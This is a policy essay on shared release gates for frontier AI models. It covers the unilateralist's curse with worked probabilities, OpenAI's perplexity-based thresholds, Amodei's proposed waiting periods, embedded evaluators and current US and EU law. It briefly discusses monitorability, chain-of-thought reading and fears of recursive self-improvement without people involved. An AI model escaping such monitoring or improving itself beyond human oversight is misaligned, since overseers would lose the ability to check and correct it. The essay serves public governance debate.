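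A company could keep most of this flexibility by having stricter rules take effect at once and applying looser ones only to models whose training began some months after the announcement. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not loosen a rule to clear a model that had just failed. The drawback is that a model's release might be delayed by a rule that almost everyone had come to regard as wrong. In such cases, the company could ask an outside body to approve an exception.

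But the board could abolish a notice period as easily as it could loosen a threshold, so the outside body would also need a veto over changes to the amendment procedure. Schauer doubted that rules constrain much when the same person makes and applies them, and a veto would at least give someone else some control over the rules. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious candidate, but it still has only the right to be consulted on changes to the policy.

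## Can one gate hold rival AI developers who believe different things?

Even if Anthropic's trust had a veto, it could not stop OpenAI, Google or a Chinese laboratory from releasing a dangerous model. When several companies can build similar models and each applies its own gate, the least worried company decides for everyone whether such a model is released. Philosophers have a simple model of this problem, which also gives a rough idea of how much a shared gate would help.

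### The most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin acted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If each of several actors can take a step alone, the step will happen more often than it should, even when all of them want only what is best for everybody.

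Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would be bad for the world, with a true value of −1. No developer knows this. Each makes an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero, so it has to err by more than +1. The chance of that is

*p* = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

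where Φ(1) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below 1. If *N* developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This comes to 58% for five developers and 82% for ten. The chance rises because more developers could make the mistake, even though none of them has become more reckless. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could release the model, the chance would fall to about 3%.

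AI developers will often be wrong at the same time because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and run similar tests.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, deciding alone | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| At least one of five releases | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| At least three of five agree to release | 3% | 11% | 16% |

When developers make the same errors, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but a vote among them is also less reliable. If five developers all rely on the same faulty test, their agreement is no better evidence than one developer's opinion. Rivals who want a common gate therefore need one rule and several independent ways of checking whether a model satisfies it.

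The model also treats disagreement as random noise, but a committed optimist consistently leans toward release. If one of the five developers always overrates a release by 1, and errors are otherwise independent, that developer would release the bad model half the time. The chance that somebody releases it rises from 58% to 75% if each developer decides alone, but only from 3% to 7% under majority rule. If three of the five share this bias, the chance of a bad decision under majority rule is 24%, so an industry vote is poor protection against a belief that most of the industry holds.

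Bostrom and colleagues also worry that a vote among those able to carry out a project will favour it, since some people lack that ability only because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, researchers who refuse to build frontier models have nothing to release, so they would have no vote. Millions of other people would live with the result, which is an argument for letting more people vote. It may also be unfair to count the vote of someone who intends to ignore the outcome.

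A developer that can't arrange a vote can still raise its own bar for release. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it ask how far to trust its estimate if every rival's is lower, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In their example, true values vary around zero as much as the errors in the estimates do, and four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate exceeds 1. For the release worth −1, this would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to about 9%. If one of the four kept its bar at zero, the chance would be 21%.

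Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single developer can block a good release. If a release has a true value of +1, at least three of five developers would agree to it 97% of the time, but all five would agree only 42% of the time. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a good resolution in the same way.

History also gives some reason to be glad of people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved the historical record, but they suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply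 to their paper, builds on that concession. It also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thieves have copied.

Scientists have kept to a shared gate at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. But they had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and they had to wait only months.

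### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Common standards would let a careful company slow down without falling behind careless competitors.

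OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and the passage has *n* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower score means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

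Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. A number is attractive when people disagree about the danger, because an optimist and a pessimist can both see that 0.69 is below 0.70, just as they could both read a hydrogen gauge.

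But NASA's engineers understood the danger of leaking hydrogen, whereas nobody knows what a model with a score of 0.69 can do. Pachocki acknowledged that the abilities that appeared at each score weren't obvious beforehand. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The score is therefore more useful as a signal to stop and examine the model than as a measure of danger.

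Comparing companies is harder still, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 800 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.80 per token. If the second splits it into 1,143 tokens, it scores 0.70. A gate that stops models scoring below 0.75 would stop the second but not the first. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

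Choosing the test passage is harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI used a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. Rivals can't run their models on secret code, but if OpenAI published the sample, it could end up in everyone's training data. Different training data would also make one company's model better at code and another's better at novels. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

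The score also doesn't measure what a developer adds after pretraining. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, the company trained its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more useful. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Zvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured, and OpenAI admits that its sample was small.

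These weaknesses would matter less if everyone wanted an accurate result. Once the score can stop a project, a developer has a reason to score badly on purpose, for example by leaving out training data that resembles the test. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which makes this kind of manipulation harder.

The pass criterion is vaguer than the trigger. OpenAI wants the first criterion to concern monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Pachocki's example of a concrete milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree that a model had reached 0.70 but disagree about whether anyone could monitor it.

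Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and OpenAI's statement of 30 November names no assessor or penalty. Still, the proposal put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because publishing the scores gave competitors useful information. A fixed limit would also constrain the leading company most, since the others could keep improving until they reached the limit. It is impossible to check whether OpenAI leads on this measure, because its rivals have not published their scores.

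### Waiting before the next model

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day as OpenAI. He wants a law rather than an agreement, and it would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
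2. A government agency, or outsiders with a government licence, must test models and audit companies. Under a clear procedure, the authorities may block a model's training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Independent evaluators must have access like that of employees.
4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency may extend the wait.
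5. The authorities may block a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching standards of safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei fears full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better one with no people involved. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The comparison is fairly apt, because a fixed wait matters more as the cycle gets faster. The figures below show how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it had to finish the wait before starting the next one.

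| Working time per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

With a 75-day wait, a company could never build more than five generations a year, however good its models became at research. Staff and older models would keep working during that time, so the wait would slow a company less than one would expect from these figures.

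An optimist might refuse a 75-day wait because, by the same arithmetic, someone who thinks the cycle will stay at 120 days would lose more than a third of their progress for protection against something they don't expect. With a 14-day wait, they would lose about a tenth. An if-then version that starts with a short wait and lengthens it as the cycle speeds up might suit both camps better. Amodei's provision for extensions could work like that if the law specified when the agency should use it.

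Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that the company might lengthen it over time and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic sensibly exempts safety and security research, but research on controlling a model can also reveal how to improve it, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. It also decides which models advance the frontier enough to require the wait. A company that wanted to avoid the wait could make many small improvements and claim that none was large enough.

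### Evaluators inside the company

Rival developers may want to slow down together and still fail, because neither can see what the other is doing. Suppose that, compared with carrying on, a worried developer values a joint pause at +30 and pausing alone at −70. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to pause too. An inspector both companies trusted could raise its confidence above that level.

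An embedded evaluator might be able to hold rival developers to one gate. The evaluator works for an outside body but can see a company's systems much as an employee can. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ball (2026) highlights his reason in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

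METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if both contracts allowed it, METR could tell each company whether the other was keeping to a common standard without revealing trade secrets. But one assessor's mistakes would affect both companies, like the identical errors in the voting example. People who think responsible scaling policies are alarmist may also refuse to accept METR as neutral, because it invented them.

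Zvi thinks that Anthropic, like OpenAI, gives its evaluators less access than it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds full access expensive and annoying. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects is not much better placed than a reader of its reports. But an evaluator with full access may start to think like the staff after a year in the same offices, as BP's supervisors came to think like the drilling crew.

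Evaluators also can't stop anything unless someone gives them the power to, and better information won't persuade a developer who sees no danger. If such a developer values even a joint pause at −20, it will carry on whether or not its rivals pause, and an inspector can only report this. Amodei wants a legal power to block models because of companies like this.

### What the law requires now

No American law gives anyone that power over frontier models in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure,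 SB 315.

| | Who assesses the model | Official approval before release? | Largest legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework; the attorney general can sue over breaches | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer; a state office oversees it and the attorney general can sue | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
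| EU AI Act | The developer; the European Commission's AI Office can also run its own evaluation | No, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | No | None |

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't decide what the framework has to promise, so the developer can write a less demanding one. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he complains that a company can submit one document for the law and use a different one "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a lawyer would hesitate to make every voluntary ambition legally binding,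 but the stricter promises may then be unenforceable in court.

SB 53's fines are also small. For any company large enough to fall under the law's main duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $100 million by releasing a model early. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the company would have reason to wait if it thought the chance of paying that fine was more than one in six. California's law may still work by embarrassing companies, as when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex.

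In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in America and around the world. That is plausible, because a developer will seldom want a separate safety process for each state. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is now advancing too fast for laws that only require companies to describe their safety practices, and that governments need to play a larger part.

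The EU's rules come closest to a shared gate. They cover the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But this mostly happens after the developer has decided to release the model, and a company could keep its most powerful model out of Europe.

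On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, have very different views of the danger. They could agree partly because the accord has no legal force. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

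### Who should hold the gate?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. As reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and then shut newcomers out, since they can afford many lawyers.

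The model of the curse gives his first objection some support. A regulator who judges releases only as well as a typical developer will approve the release worth −1 in 16% of cases. That is far below the 58% when any of five developers can act alone, but well above the 3% when a majority of the five must approve. The same regulator would wrongly block a release worth +1 in 16% of cases. A panel of assessors with different methods and employers would make fewer mistakes of both kinds. It would also be harder to capture, and a right of appeal would help against officials who abuse their power.

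His second objection is harder to answer. Amodei's proposal exempts small companies until they approach the frontier, when they would have to pass tests that the incumbents had helped to design. Altman said of OpenAI's proposal, in a post that Gupta quotes, that "it is not a natural position for me to be excited about". He and Amodei may sincerely want limits and also benefit from them, so a sceptic could believe Altman and still want somebody else to write the tests.

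American politicians also disagree about whether states may set their own rules. If a developer needed approval from five states, each would have something like a veto, and by the earlier arithmetic a good release would get through only 42% of the time. This is a fair argument for a single national rule, but the state laws in force mainly require disclosure, and in 2025 their opponents tried to override them without replacing them with federal law. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

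In September 2026, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). According to InfoCom, he has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. His position leaves the decision to one person's judgement on the day, which is what a release gate is supposed to avoid. Companies also can't plan around that judgement, because a president may change his mind or lose an election. But Trump was elected, unlike Amodei, so a voter might reasonably prefer the president's judgement to a test that an AI company proposed.

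The concern about China is serious because a national gate leaves each country free to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues noted that when people defer to national laws, the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two waits of 60 to 90 days would total four to six months. If they delayed American companies by that much in one year, and Chinese companies didn't slow down, a six-month lead would be mostly or entirely gone.

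Amodei proposes slowing China down too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. This might preserve the lead, but it gives Beijing little reason to accept an American gate as a neutral safety rule. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The channel could help both sides after an accident, but it doesn't require either of them to stop before one happens.

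Other critics think a gate concedes too much. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is formally a gate with two pass criteria, but it takes the assessment away from the companies. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since only the reason about authoritarian states depends on some country being left out.

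Much of this dispute depends on how many mistakes people think the world can survive. Suppose a majority of five assessors wrongly passes a dangerous model 3% of the time, and developers submit 20 such models. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one model gets through. Someone who thinks a single mistake could kill everybody will find that intolerable and want a ban. A developer who expects to be able to withdraw a bad model and repair the damage would be happy with a 3% error rate.
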